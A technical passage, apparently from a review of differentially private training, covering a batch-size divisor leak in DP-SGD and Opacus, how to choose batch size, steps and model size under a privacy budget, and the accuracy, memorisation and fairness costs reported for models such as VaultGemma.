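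Matrix factorisation generalises the recipe by making the noise at each step a weighted mix of all the fresh draws so far. Before training, the trainer chooses the matrix of weights to minimise the noise in the running totals at a given μ. The software has to store or regenerate some of the earlier draws, each as large as the model.

Ertan and van Dijk cite two recent papers that combine correlated noise with random batches. Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used random allocation for a single epoch and calculated the privacy guarantee by simulating the privacy loss many times. Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026) calculated such guarantees without simulation.

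### A divisor that gives the record away

Training code divides the noisy sum by a batch size before updating the weights. Dividing by a constant doesn't affect privacy, but some code divides by the number of records drawn, or by an expected batch size qn computed from the dataset. Under the add-or-remove rule, neighbouring datasets have different n, so the divisor and the strength of the noise differ between them. Wang and colleagues show that this can break the privacy guarantee.

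If q is fixed and the code divides by qn, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σC/(qn). Adding one record reduces it to σC/(q(n + 1)). The standard accounting misses this change because it covers only how far a record shifts the sum. An attacker can measure the standard deviation by averaging over all the weights. With a million weights, a single step gives it to within 0.07%, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 records changes it by 0.1%.

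Relative entropy, the average of the privacy loss, gives the size of the leak. For two normal distributions with the same mean whose variances have the ratio r, it is ½(r − 1 − ln r). Here r is (n/(n + 1))², or about 1 − 2/n, and the formula gives about 1/n² per weight. The noise on the d weights is independent, so each step leaks about d/n². A Gaussian release has a relative entropy of μ²/2, so the divisor alone is worth

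μ ≈ √(2d)/n per step, or √(2dT)/n over T steps.

Wang and colleagues examined models with 26,010 and 1,485,217 weights. If the larger one trains on 60,000 images for 200 steps with q = 0.005 and σ = 10, the divisor contributes μ ≈ 0.41 and the record's own gradient only about 0.007. Nearly all of the leakage therefore comes from the divisor, which the accountant leaves out. Fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on 10,000 records would leak far more, with μ ≈ 4.5 from a single step.

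Random batches do not hide this leak when the model has many more weights than the dataset has records. The gradients of the n records span at most n dimensions of the weight space. In the remaining dimensions the update is pure noise, and an attacker who knows the gradients can measure the spread of the noise there, whichever records were in the batch.

Unlike dividing by qn, dividing by the actual batch size lets a record change the divisor only when the software draws that record. Wang and colleagues found that this variant leaks more as q grows. On the full set of 60,000 images at q = 0.7, their bound for it stayed close to the claimed guarantee, while the bounds for methods that divide by qn were noticeably weaker than claimed.

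They also tested four published training methods by running a single step many times on neighbouring datasets of four and five images, with σ = 10 and 10,000 trials per result. All four leaked more than their stated guarantees allow. These tests show that the error is real, but they covered only one step on datasets far smaller than those used in practice. For realistic datasets the evidence comes from calculation, because the tests require too much computation as n grows.

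### What Opacus divides by

Three of the four methods use Opacus, so Wang and colleagues read through its code from version 0.9.0 to 1.5.4. With the default settings they found three divisors:

- Versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size.
- Versions 0.14 and 0.15 divide by the expected batch size, qn.
- Versions from 1.0 on divide by qn rounded down to a whole number.

The paper's introduction dates the rounded divisor to version 1.5, but its version table and its description of the tested methods both place it at 1.0.

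Rounding the divisor removes the leak for most dataset sizes and makes it much worse for the rest. With q = 0.005, adding a record usually leaves the divisor unchanged, so the ordinary guarantee holds. But 140,199 records give a divisor of 700, and 140,200 give 701, so the noise changes by one part in 700 instead of one part in 140,000. In the formula for the leak, 700 takes the place of n, and a single step has μ ≈ 0.33 for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one. Training on exactly 140,200 records exposes every one of them in this way, because removing any record changes the divisor, while removing one from a dataset of 140,300 does not.

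Tudor Cebere and colleagues reported a related problem to the Opacus developers in 2023. On a small dataset, they measured a leakage of about 2.5, while the built-in accountant gave 1.2. They found no gap on large datasets, possibly because their models had few weights and the leak grows with the number of weights.

### A fixed public divisor

The remedy is to divide by a public constant, which van Dijk and Ertan point out is only further processing of a private result. Wang and colleagues prove the same for the rounded divisor when it is equal on both datasets. In their algorithm for random allocation, Ertan and van Dijk choose a public number N₀ at least as large as the dataset, pad the dataset to N₀ with blank records and always divide by N₀/M.

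The zero-out rule also prevents this leak, because both neighbouring datasets have n entries and so the divisor is the same. VaultGemma's guarantee uses this rule, so the leak does not affect it. Even under the add-or-remove rule, the leak would have been tiny for VaultGemma, with μ of about 0.001 over the whole run, because its dataset has billions of sequences.

The harm from the error also depends on what the attacker already knows. The noise reveals only the dataset's size, which many developers publish anyway. Publishing the exact size, n, already breaks an add-or-remove guarantee, because someone who knows all the other records can compare their count with n to tell whether the remaining record was included. A trainer who wants to publish n should therefore state the guarantee under the zero-out or replacement rule.

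Under the add-or-remove rule, the trainer has to fix the divisor as a constant, such as 256, before looking at the data. The trainer also has to fix q and T in advance, though code often derives them from the length of the dataset. In Opacus 1.5.4, setting the `loss_reduction` option to "sum" turns off the division, and the trainer can then divide the learning rate by the constant instead.

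## Choosing batch size, training length and model size under a fixed budget

After fixing ε, δ and a dataset of n records, a trainer still has to choose the batch size B, the number of steps T and the number of parameters d. These choices mostly trade quality against compute in ordinary training, but in private training they also determine how much noise each update contains.

### Comparing the noise with the signal

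DP-SGD adds a noise vector of length about σC√d to the summed gradients. Dividing by the batch size gives

noise length ≈ σC√d/B.

An average of clipped gradients is never longer than C, so σ√d/B is the ratio of the noise's length to that of the strongest possible signal. For VaultGemma, σ/B is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the noise is about 4% as long as C.

For a given model, the noise therefore depends on σ/B, the noise-to-batch ratio. Random batches add a second error because each batch only approximates the full dataset, but this error is at most about C/√B, or 0.0014C for VaultGemma. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) reports privacy noise with a norm 26 to 192 times this bound in its language experiments.

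The limit formula shows what controls σ/B. When σ is well above 1, μ ≈ q√T/σ, and since q = B/n,

σ/B ≈ √T/(nμ).

The noise in each step's average gradient does not depend on the batch size B. A larger batch uses each record more often, which requires more noise, but dividing by B cancels the increase. Doubling the number of records halves the noise per step, and quadrupling the number of steps doubles it.

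Under a fixed privacy budget, taking more steps does not average out the noise as it would in ordinary training. If a trainer takes four times as many steps at a quarter of the learning rate, each step needs twice the noise but moves the weights a quarter as far, so it adds half as much noise to the weights as before. Because the noise is independent across steps, four of these steps together add the same amount as one original step. Longer training helps only if the model needs more steps to learn.

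This cancellation breaks down as σ approaches 1, so larger batches still help when σ is near 1. The table shows results from the limit formula for 50,000 records, 10,000 steps and μ = 0.5, equivalent to ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Batch size | σ | Noise length with a million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.79 | 6.3C |
| 250 | 1.2 | 4.8C |
| 500 | 2.1 | 4.2C |
| 5,000 | 20 | 4.0C |
| 50,000 | 200 | 4.0C |

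Increasing the batch size from 125 to 500 records cuts the noise by a third and takes four times the computation. A further increase to 50,000 records takes 100 times as much computation again but cuts the noise by only about 5%. The formula underestimates the noise for the smallest batch, so the true gain from enlarging that batch is larger.

As a rule of thumb, increasing the batch size brings diminishing returns beyond about B = n√(ε/T), which is about 700 here. For VaultGemma, with an estimated 12.7 billion sequences, this threshold is about 57 million, more than 100 times the batch size Google used. With enough computing power, a batch that large could have made the noise roughly 15 times weaker at the same ε.

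Most trainers have a fixed amount of computation, so a larger batch means fewer steps. With E passes over the data, T = En/B and the ratio becomes √(E/(nB))/μ. Quadrupling the batch halves the noise but leaves a quarter of the steps. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, the best batch sizes gave a noise length of 0.4C to 0.6C for a two-million-parameter image classifier and 0.7C to 2.4C for a 30-million-parameter language model. These ranges are a reasonable starting point for small runs, but they probably do not carry over to large ones, since VaultGemma's noise length was 0.04C.

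Batch size also affects privacy, even when (ε, δ) is fixed. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang et al., 2025) held ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸ fixed and varied the batch size. Some settings had almost the same predicted loss but very different exposure to membership inference, and beyond a certain batch size both loss and exposure got worse. Anyone comparing batch sizes should therefore compare whole trade-off curves, or at least μ.

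### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many smaller runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. Under a widely used 2022 law for ordinary language models, the recommended amount of training is about 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues extended scaling laws to private training.

They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Each run used 512-token sequences, batches of 1,024 and up to 128,000 steps, and they tried 18 levels of noise. They set σ/B directly instead of targeting a particular ε, recorded the loss, and then calculated which combinations of ε, n, B and T would produce that ratio. One run could therefore provide results for many privacy budgets.

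To find the best settings for a budget, their software lists combinations of d, B and T that need the same amount of computation, which they estimate as 6dBST operations, where S is the number of tokens per sequence. An accountant gives σ/B for each combination, and the software looks up the expected loss by interpolating between the measured runs. The researchers also fitted an explicit formula:

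loss ≈ L₀ + a/d^0.47 + b/N^0.12 + c·d^0.07·x^0.95.

Here N is the number of sequences processed, L₀, a, b and c are constants, and x = 1/(1 + e^(−(ln(σ/B) + 8)/1.6)). x stays near 0 when there is little noise, rises steeply around σ/B = 0.0003, and levels off near 1 when noise prevents most of the learning. Because of the factor d^0.07, doubling the model's size makes the same σ/B about 5% more harmful. The researchers chose the S-shaped curve only for its fit, so they relied on interpolation for their main results.

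Under their laws, private training works best with much smaller models and much larger batches than non-private training. With 100 million records and 10²² operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, they recommend 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter. In a test with 10 million records, a model with 335 million parameters and a batch size of 1,295, which is close to the usual advice for non-private training, performed very poorly at most values of ε. Well-chosen settings matched the best of three fixed configurations with a fifth of the computation.

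Extra computation eventually stops helping unless ε or n also grows. The table lists some of the points where this happened, with δ = 10⁻⁸.

| Records n | ε | Operations | Parameters | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 64 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 20 million | 19,000 | 4.63 |
| 10⁶ | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 23,000 | 4.62 |
| 10⁶ | 64 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 190,000 | 2.82 |
| 10⁷ | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 |

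Training on ten times as many records helps as much as raising ε from 4 to 64. This follows from the formula σ/B ≈ √T/(nμ). At this δ, raising ε from 4 to 64 raises μ from about 0.7 to 7.1, so nμ is the same in each pair of rows. If more data exist, collecting them is therefore a much better way to improve a private model than weakening its guarantee.

The laws assume that a batch of 1,024 behaves like a batch of several hundred thousand at the same σ/B. When the researchers tested this on their smallest model at σ/B ≈ 0.00003, the loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. They ruled out the learning rate as the cause and found no bug, but could not explain the difference. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave nearly the same results, so the error this causes in the forecasts is probably small.

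Google made three changes before using the laws for *VaultGemma*. For each model size and noise level, it trained at seven learning rates, fitted a parabola to the final losses and used the rate at its lowest point. It also made five separate runs of different lengths, because the loss partway through a long run is higher than the loss a shorter run would reach. Finally, it fitted a curve to those five results and used it to fill in a dense grid of losses for interpolation. The forecast was within 1% of VaultGemma's actual loss. This is only one run, but it was far larger than those used to fit the original laws.

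VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, well within the recommended range. Google also shortened its sequences to 1,024 tokens. Computation grows in proportion to sequence length, so halving the length allows a batch twice as large with the same computation. But each record then contains less text, so the same ε protects less of a long document.

### Starting from a public model

A model that has already learned from public data needs fewer private steps and can reach good accuracy by changing fewer of its weights. Both reduce the noise length. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares private classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best classifier without pre-training reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pre-trained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

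They nevertheless object to calling such models private. Their main example is Peter W., a real person whose phone number GPT-2 had memorised from a web page. Private fine-tuning, even at ε = 0.1, would not remove the number. Peter W. had published it for one purpose, but other people's data reach the web without their knowledge. For example, GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a private political chat whose participants probably did not know anyone had recorded it.

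Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual experiments measure private learning. Every category in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs, also appears in ImageNet, so a model pre-trained on ImageNet has little left to learn. CLIP, an image model trained on web data, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without training on that dataset. Medical records may have much less in common with public data. Later experiments with chest X-rays came close to non-private accuracy, but they did not include private training from scratch for comparison, so they do not show how much the public data contributed.

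The privacy objection concerns the source of the data, so a trainer can meet it by using curated or consented text, or a model like VaultGemma, which was trained privately from the start. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) describes PrivTab, a model pre-trained on millions of simulated tables that contain no one's data. PrivTab reads a sensitive table once and produces a noisy summary from which it makes all its predictions. It beat private logistic regression and a small private neural network at moderate and strong privacy levels. Realistic text is much harder to simulate than realistic tables.

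If several public datasets are available, private data can help choose among them. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses a short private computation to set the mix for pre-training, then fine-tunes privately on data such as the Enron emails. Because the mix depends on private records, the trainer has to count that computation's privacy loss toward the total ε.

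### Training fewer parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. With 128 times fewer parameters, the norm of the noise vector is about 11 times smaller.

The standard guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters, as *DP-SAPF* (2026) confirms for LoRA. Training fewer parameters instead helps with accuracy and memory, and *PrivMedChat* (2026) notes that the saved memory allows larger batches. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) finds that a random low-rank projection can sometimes lower ε at the same σ. A trainer who wants to claim the lower ε needs that paper's analysis, because a standard accountant does not include this effect.

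LoRA also has a weakness under noise, because many pairs of thin matrices have the same product, but noise changes that product by different amounts. Suppose a single weight is the product of two numbers, and each receives noise of standard deviation 0.01. If both are 1, the product changes by about 0.014. If they are 10 and 0.1, the product is still 1, but it changes by about 0.1. Wang and Zhang (2026) show in *PRISM* that this amplification has no upper limit, and propose a method whose noise depends only on the product.

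Restricting training to a few directions in weight space shortens the noise vector even more. In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters. They trained all the weights for one pass, recorded how the weights moved, and kept the 32 main directions (64 for one task). In the second stage, they projected each record's gradient onto those directions before clipping it and adding noise. With 32 coordinates instead of 125 million, the noise vector is about 2,000 times shorter at the same σ. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4 for judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

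| Training method | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, without privacy | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| All parameters, private | 75.9% | 60.0% |
| LoRA, private | 88.8% | 80.5% |
| Subspace, main result | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| Subspace, directions also found privately | 78.9% | 65.7% |

The main result seems to rely on directions found without noise, in which case the ε = 4 guarantee would not cover them. When Zheng and colleagues spent ε = 3 on finding the directions and ε = 1 on training, most of the gain disappeared and LoRA was clearly better. Directions from a different set of film reviews gave 90.1% on SST-2, only slightly above LoRA, and this method is validly private if those reviews are public.

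The private baselines also look weak. All methods used batches of 32, far too small to benefit from the noise formula above. The published algorithm adds noise of standard deviation σC to the averaged gradient instead of σC/32. If the code does the same, it adds 32 times as much noise as necessary, which hurts full training most.

Another approach is to train only some of the layers. Ranking layers by their gradients would use private data, and noise could scramble the ranking. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first uses part of the privacy budget to generate private synthetic data. It then tests groups of layers on those data, under the most harmful disturbance of the same size as the expected noise, and fine-tunes the best group on the real records. Choosing the layers uses no additional privacy budget because it relies only on the synthetic data. At ε = 5, including the budget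 used to choose the layers, the method gave a small gain in the average accuracy of OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter language model, from 65.0% to 67.3% over four tasks.

### Paying for tuning

Trainers usually try several learning rates or batch sizes and keep the best. If they compare the results on private data, the choice can reveal something about the records. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier without privacy on 40 points, then added eight outliers. The best value of one setting changed visibly, so anyone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data. Training the final model privately with that value would not undo the leak.

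Making every trial run private solves the problem, but the privacy losses add up. In the worst case, releasing the best of m ε-private runs gives a total privacy loss of mε. The trainer can avoid this by drawing a number K from a fixed distribution, training K models with randomly chosen settings, and releasing only the best one. Each run's ε must cover its score as well as its model. For runs with δ = 0, Liu and Talwar proved in 2019 that the total privacy loss is at most 3ε if K follows a geometric distribution, and Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a logarithmic one. Neither bound depends on the average number of runs.

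A run with μ = 0.45 has ε of about 2.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ under Rényi accounting. By their result for Gaussian noise, a search with 10 such runs on average has ε of about 3.5, while composing 10 runs gives about 7.8. However, the number of runs, K, varies widely. With the logarithmic distribution and an average of 10, the search tries only one setting 27% of the time. K is more predictable with a Poisson distribution, which also gave the best accuracy for a given budget when they tuned a learning rate for recognising handwritten digits.

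Since tuning can double or triple ε, Papernot and Steinke suggest reporting ε both with and without the search. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, also let the trainer search over ε, for example to find the smallest value that gives acceptable accuracy. The total privacy loss is at most twice the original budget. Their guarantee is ex post, meaning that the stated privacy loss depends on which model the trainer releases. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) warns that releasing the best model does not identify the best settings. A good result may come more from a lucky noise draw than from the settings, so another team that copies them may do worse.

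A trainer can also tune hyperparameters in a separate private stage and keep the rest of the budget for the final run. Because the squares of μ add, using half of μ² for tuning leaves the final run with μ/√2, which requires about 41% more noise when σ is well above 1. Tuning on public data avoids this extra noise, though the best settings may differ on the private data.

VaultGemma's ε covers only its final run of 100,000 steps. Google chose the settings for that run using scaling laws fitted to many earlier runs, which the privacy accounting does not include. If those runs used the same text, the batch size and learning rate also depended on that text. With billions of sequences, any one sequence is very unlikely to have changed these settings, but the stated guarantee doesn't cover that possibility.

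## How much accuracy private training loses

In recent experiments, private training has lowered accuracy by anywhere from about five to more than thirty percentage points. The loss depends mostly on how much the model had already learned from public data and how strong the noise was relative to the batch size. Losses on rare facts and small groups can be larger than average scores show.

### Language models trained from scratch

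VaultGemma was the largest open language model trained entirely with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The paper *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 1.5B, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers and the score expected from random guessing.

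| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (likely next event) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given | 33 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
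| TriviaQA (trivia, no answer choices) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | near 0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 on every benchmark, by 3 points on SIQA and by 29 on TriviaQA, which tests recall of individual facts. On ARC-Challenge it is barely better than guessing. Its BoolQ score is also weak, because always answering "yes" on that benchmark would score about 62%.

Google describes VaultGemma's usefulness as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is roughly right for GPT-2, which beats VaultGemma on three of their six shared benchmarks and loses on the other three. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is higher than Gemma 3's, which is surprising and may be an error. On the other five benchmarks, GPT-2 averages 47.5% and VaultGemma 46.4%. But GPT-2 has 50% more parameters, and VaultGemma learned from far more text.

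Some of the accuracy gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older recipe rather than from private training. VaultGemma uses the data mixture of the earlier Gemma 2 series and reads only 1,024 tokens at a time. The testing conditions are also slightly unclear. Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, gives the same scores as the technical report but lists HellaSwag with ten worked examples in the prompt, while the report lists it with none.

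VaultGemma scored lower, but Google found no memorisation in it. Google took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced those tokens, even when Google allowed differences of up to 10%. In the same test, Gemma 2 2B reproduced about 400 samples per million and Gemma 3 1B about five. Since VaultGemma and Gemma 2 share a data mixture, the difference between them is strong evidence that private training reduced memorisation. The comparison with Gemma 3 is weak evidence, because a model that reproduces two or three samples per million could easily reproduce none in a test of this size.

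The samples were also mostly ordinary text that probably occurred once or a few times. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used sequences that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. Given the first 50 tokens of each sequence, VaultGemma completed the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of 14,460 cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

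This result is consistent with the guarantee. Five copies of a sequence count as five records, so together they have a weaker guarantee of ε = 10, and Google's much larger dataset may contain many more copies. Outsiders also cannot check which of the sequences Google used. The test shows that private training protects text repeated across the web much less than text that appears once.

### Image classification

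Researchers have measured the accuracy lost to private training for longest on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Without privacy, good networks classify more than 95% of the test images correctly. The private results below all treat one image as a record, use δ = 10⁻⁵ and involve no pre-training on real photographs.

In 2021, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh reached 69.3% accuracy at ε = 3 in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*. They fed the network hand-designed features, which worked better than having a private network learn its own. A year later, in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, Soham De and colleagues trained a 40-layer network from scratch to 81.4% at ε = 8, where the previous best was 71.7%. They used batches of 16,384 images and averaged the gradients of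 several altered copies of each image before clipping. Gomez and colleagues later recalculated the ε of this run as 7.45.

Stronger privacy still reduced accuracy much more. In 2023, Xinyu Tang and colleagues raised the best published accuracy at ε = 1 from 60.6% to 72.3% by first training on computer-generated patterns that contain nobody's data. Even so, their model made more than five times as many errors as a good non-private one.

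### Fine-tuning a public language model

Private fine-tuning usually loses less accuracy because the model already has most of the skills it needs. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned several models with LoRA on about 83,000 examples, counting each example as one record. They state δ = 10⁻⁵ for their main runs at ε = 5. The tasks were sorting news articles by topic (AG News), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and listing the personal data in a passage. For the last task, the table counts only exact matches.

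| Model and task | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, news topics | 90.1% | 77.1% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentence pairs | 79.5% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, personal data | 94.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, news topics | 92.6% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentence pairs | 87.2% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, personal data | 97.7% | 86.9% | 86.3% | 84.8% |

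On sentence pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, Llama's accuracy fell 31 points when it was trained with privacy at ε = 8, but only two more points at ε = 3. Gemma 2's accuracy fell about eight points at ε = 8 and less than one more at ε = 3.

Noise, not clipping, caused nearly all of the first drop. In a separate set of runs with identical settings, Llama scored 78.8% on sentence pairs without privacy, 80.7% with clipping alone, and 47.4% with clipping and noise at ε = 5. Gemma 2 scored 86.5%, 86.3% and 73.8%.

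Those runs used batches of 64 and three passes over the data, which requires σ to be roughly 0.4 for ε = 8 and 0.5 for ε = 3. LoRA trained about 11 million parameters in Llama, so by the formula σC√d/B the noise vector was about 21 times as long as the strongest possible signal at ε = 8, and about 26 times at ε = 3. Going from ε = 8 to ε = 3 therefore adds only a quarter as much noise as going from no privacy to ε = 8.

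This small increase in noise is enough because σ is below 1. As with VaultGemma, ε then depends on rare steps in which the noise points strongly along a record's gradient, and a slightly larger σ makes those steps far less likely. When σ is well above 1, as in De's image classifier, lowering ε from 8 to 3 takes about 2.3 times as much noise and loses more accuracy.

Extra noise also does less harm when there is already a lot of it. In the S-shaped formula that McKenna and colleagues fitted to private pre-training, the noise term would reach 86% of its maximum for the ε = 8 settings and 88% for ε = 3. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula describes a different kind of training.

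A small difference in accuracy between ε = 3 and ε = 8 can mean that noise is badly hurting both runs and that larger batches would help both. An acceptable result at ε = 8 therefore doesn't always mean that moving to ε = 3 will lose little accuracy. Tuning mattered more than ε in these experiments. At ε = 5, Gemma 2 scored 73.8% on sentence pairs with the shared settings and 79.2% with settings chosen for it, a much larger difference than the one between ε = 3 and ε = 8.

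Private fine-tuning does not seem to damage a model's existing abilities. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that privately adapted models improved on the new task with no noticeable drop in performance on text from other domains.

### False statements

Average scores can miss a loss of factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, where each 512-token sequence counted as one record. The training set included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that were newer than GPT-J's original training data.

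The researchers then gave the model each article's title and had it write the article. A second language model split the text into claims and checked each one against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that passed.

| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
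| Original GPT-J | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on older Wikipedia articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |

The model in the last row is the best baseline because it was trained to write such articles but not on the new ones. On the AI articles, training on the new articles improved the result by 7.4 points without privacy, 3.5 points at ε = 16 and 1.3 points at ε = 8. The private models therefore failed to learn most of the new facts, but they were not much more prone to false statements than the baseline. They still wrote complete, confident articles, which could mislead someone who fine-tunes a model on medical records and may expect it to know what is in them.

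Five computer science students rated claims from 30 AI articles by the non-private model and the model at ε = 16. Among articles that the software had scored at 50% or more, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Among the lower-scoring articles, the figures were 19% and 9%. The students found a larger gap than the software did, which suggests that the automatic scores understate the problem, though the sample is small. On many science topics, the private model had better perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, but was less factually accurate.

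Ramesh and colleagues traced part of the effect to flatter predictions, in which the probability is spread more evenly over the possible next tokens. In the private models, it took more tokens to cover 90% of the probability, and the number grew as ε fell. More of the probability therefore went to alternatives, some of them false. Raising the sampling temperature also flattens the predictions, but it keeps the tokens ranked in the same order. Noise can change the ranking too, as it did on the new articles.

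They reproduced the effect in a very simple model that only counts which word follows which. Its vocabulary allowed 25,000 statements about people, foods and places, of which 2,000 were true. Adding noise to the counts gave some weight to word pairs that never occurred in the data, and the share of false statements rose steadily with the noise.

VaultGemma shows the same weakness without any fine-tuning. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. These Wikipedia articles date from after 2020, so GPT-2's training data cannot include them, but VaultGemma's probably does.

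In another experiment, the researchers taught the smallest GPT-2 model invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 1,311, which protects almost nothing, the paper gives the required number of appearances as 30 in one place and 7 in another. A model that started from random weights needed 30 appearances at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at lower values.

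### Small groups

Accuracy can also fall much further for some people than for others. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training reduced accuracy most for classes and groups with few examples. A private model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the non-private model.

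Clipping and noise both make DP-SGD less accurate for small groups. Clipping shrinks their gradients more because those gradients tend to be longer, and the noise has the same strength however few records a group has. In the earlier example of 50,000 records with batches of 5,000 and σ = 20, a group that makes up 1% of the data has about 50 records in each batch. Those records can move the gradient sum by at most 50C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 20C in any one direction. The other 4,950 records can move the sum by up to 4,950C. The noise therefore has little effect on learning patterns the majority shares, but patterns specific to the small group are hard to distinguish from it.

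Later studies disagree about how general the problem is. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Victor Hansen and colleagues, 2024) tested four tasks and again found that privacy widened the gaps under ordinary training, but it narrowed them when training aimed to improve the worst-off group. *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues) found that the gaps usually shrank or hardly changed if the model's architecture was chosen to suit private training. In 2023, Leonard Berrada and colleagues reported that pre-trained medical image classifiers showed no larger gaps between demographic groups after private fine-tuning than non-private ones did.

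These results suggest that the unequal loss comes partly from weak private training and shrinks as overall accuracy improves. They don't show that it disappears for groups too small for public data to represent well. A trainer can find out only by measuring accuracy for each group, which also uses some of the privacy budget if the test records are private.

### Which losses are unavoidable

Some of the accuracy loss follows from the definition of differential privacy, whatever the training method. Dong and colleagues show that a guarantee of μ for one record implies a guarantee of kμ for a group of k records. Suppose μ = 0.5, which corresponds to ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and a model trained without a certain fact would state it correctly in 0.1% of training runs. If one record contains the fact, the trained model can state it in at most 0.5% of runs. The limit rises to 28% with five such records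 and 97% with ten.

A private method cannot reliably learn a fact that appears in only one record, because a model that recited it would reveal the record. This limit matters most when the data has many rare cases. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proved that when much of the data consists of rare types, a model has to memorise some individual examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

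GPT-2 trained at ε = 13 failed to learn a fact that appeared 60 times. This failure came from DP-SGD and the settings of the experiment, not from the definition of differential privacy. The definition's limit for 60 records together is ε = 60 × 13 = 780, which is too loose to rule anything out, so better training could in principle avoid the failure.

Bassily and colleagues proved in 2014 that the number of parameters also matters in the worst case. They considered convex problems in which no record's gradient is longer than L and the weights lie in a region of diameter R. For δ well below 1/n, every (ε, δ)-private algorithm has some dataset on which its average loss exceeds the best possible by at least about

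LR · √d / (εn),

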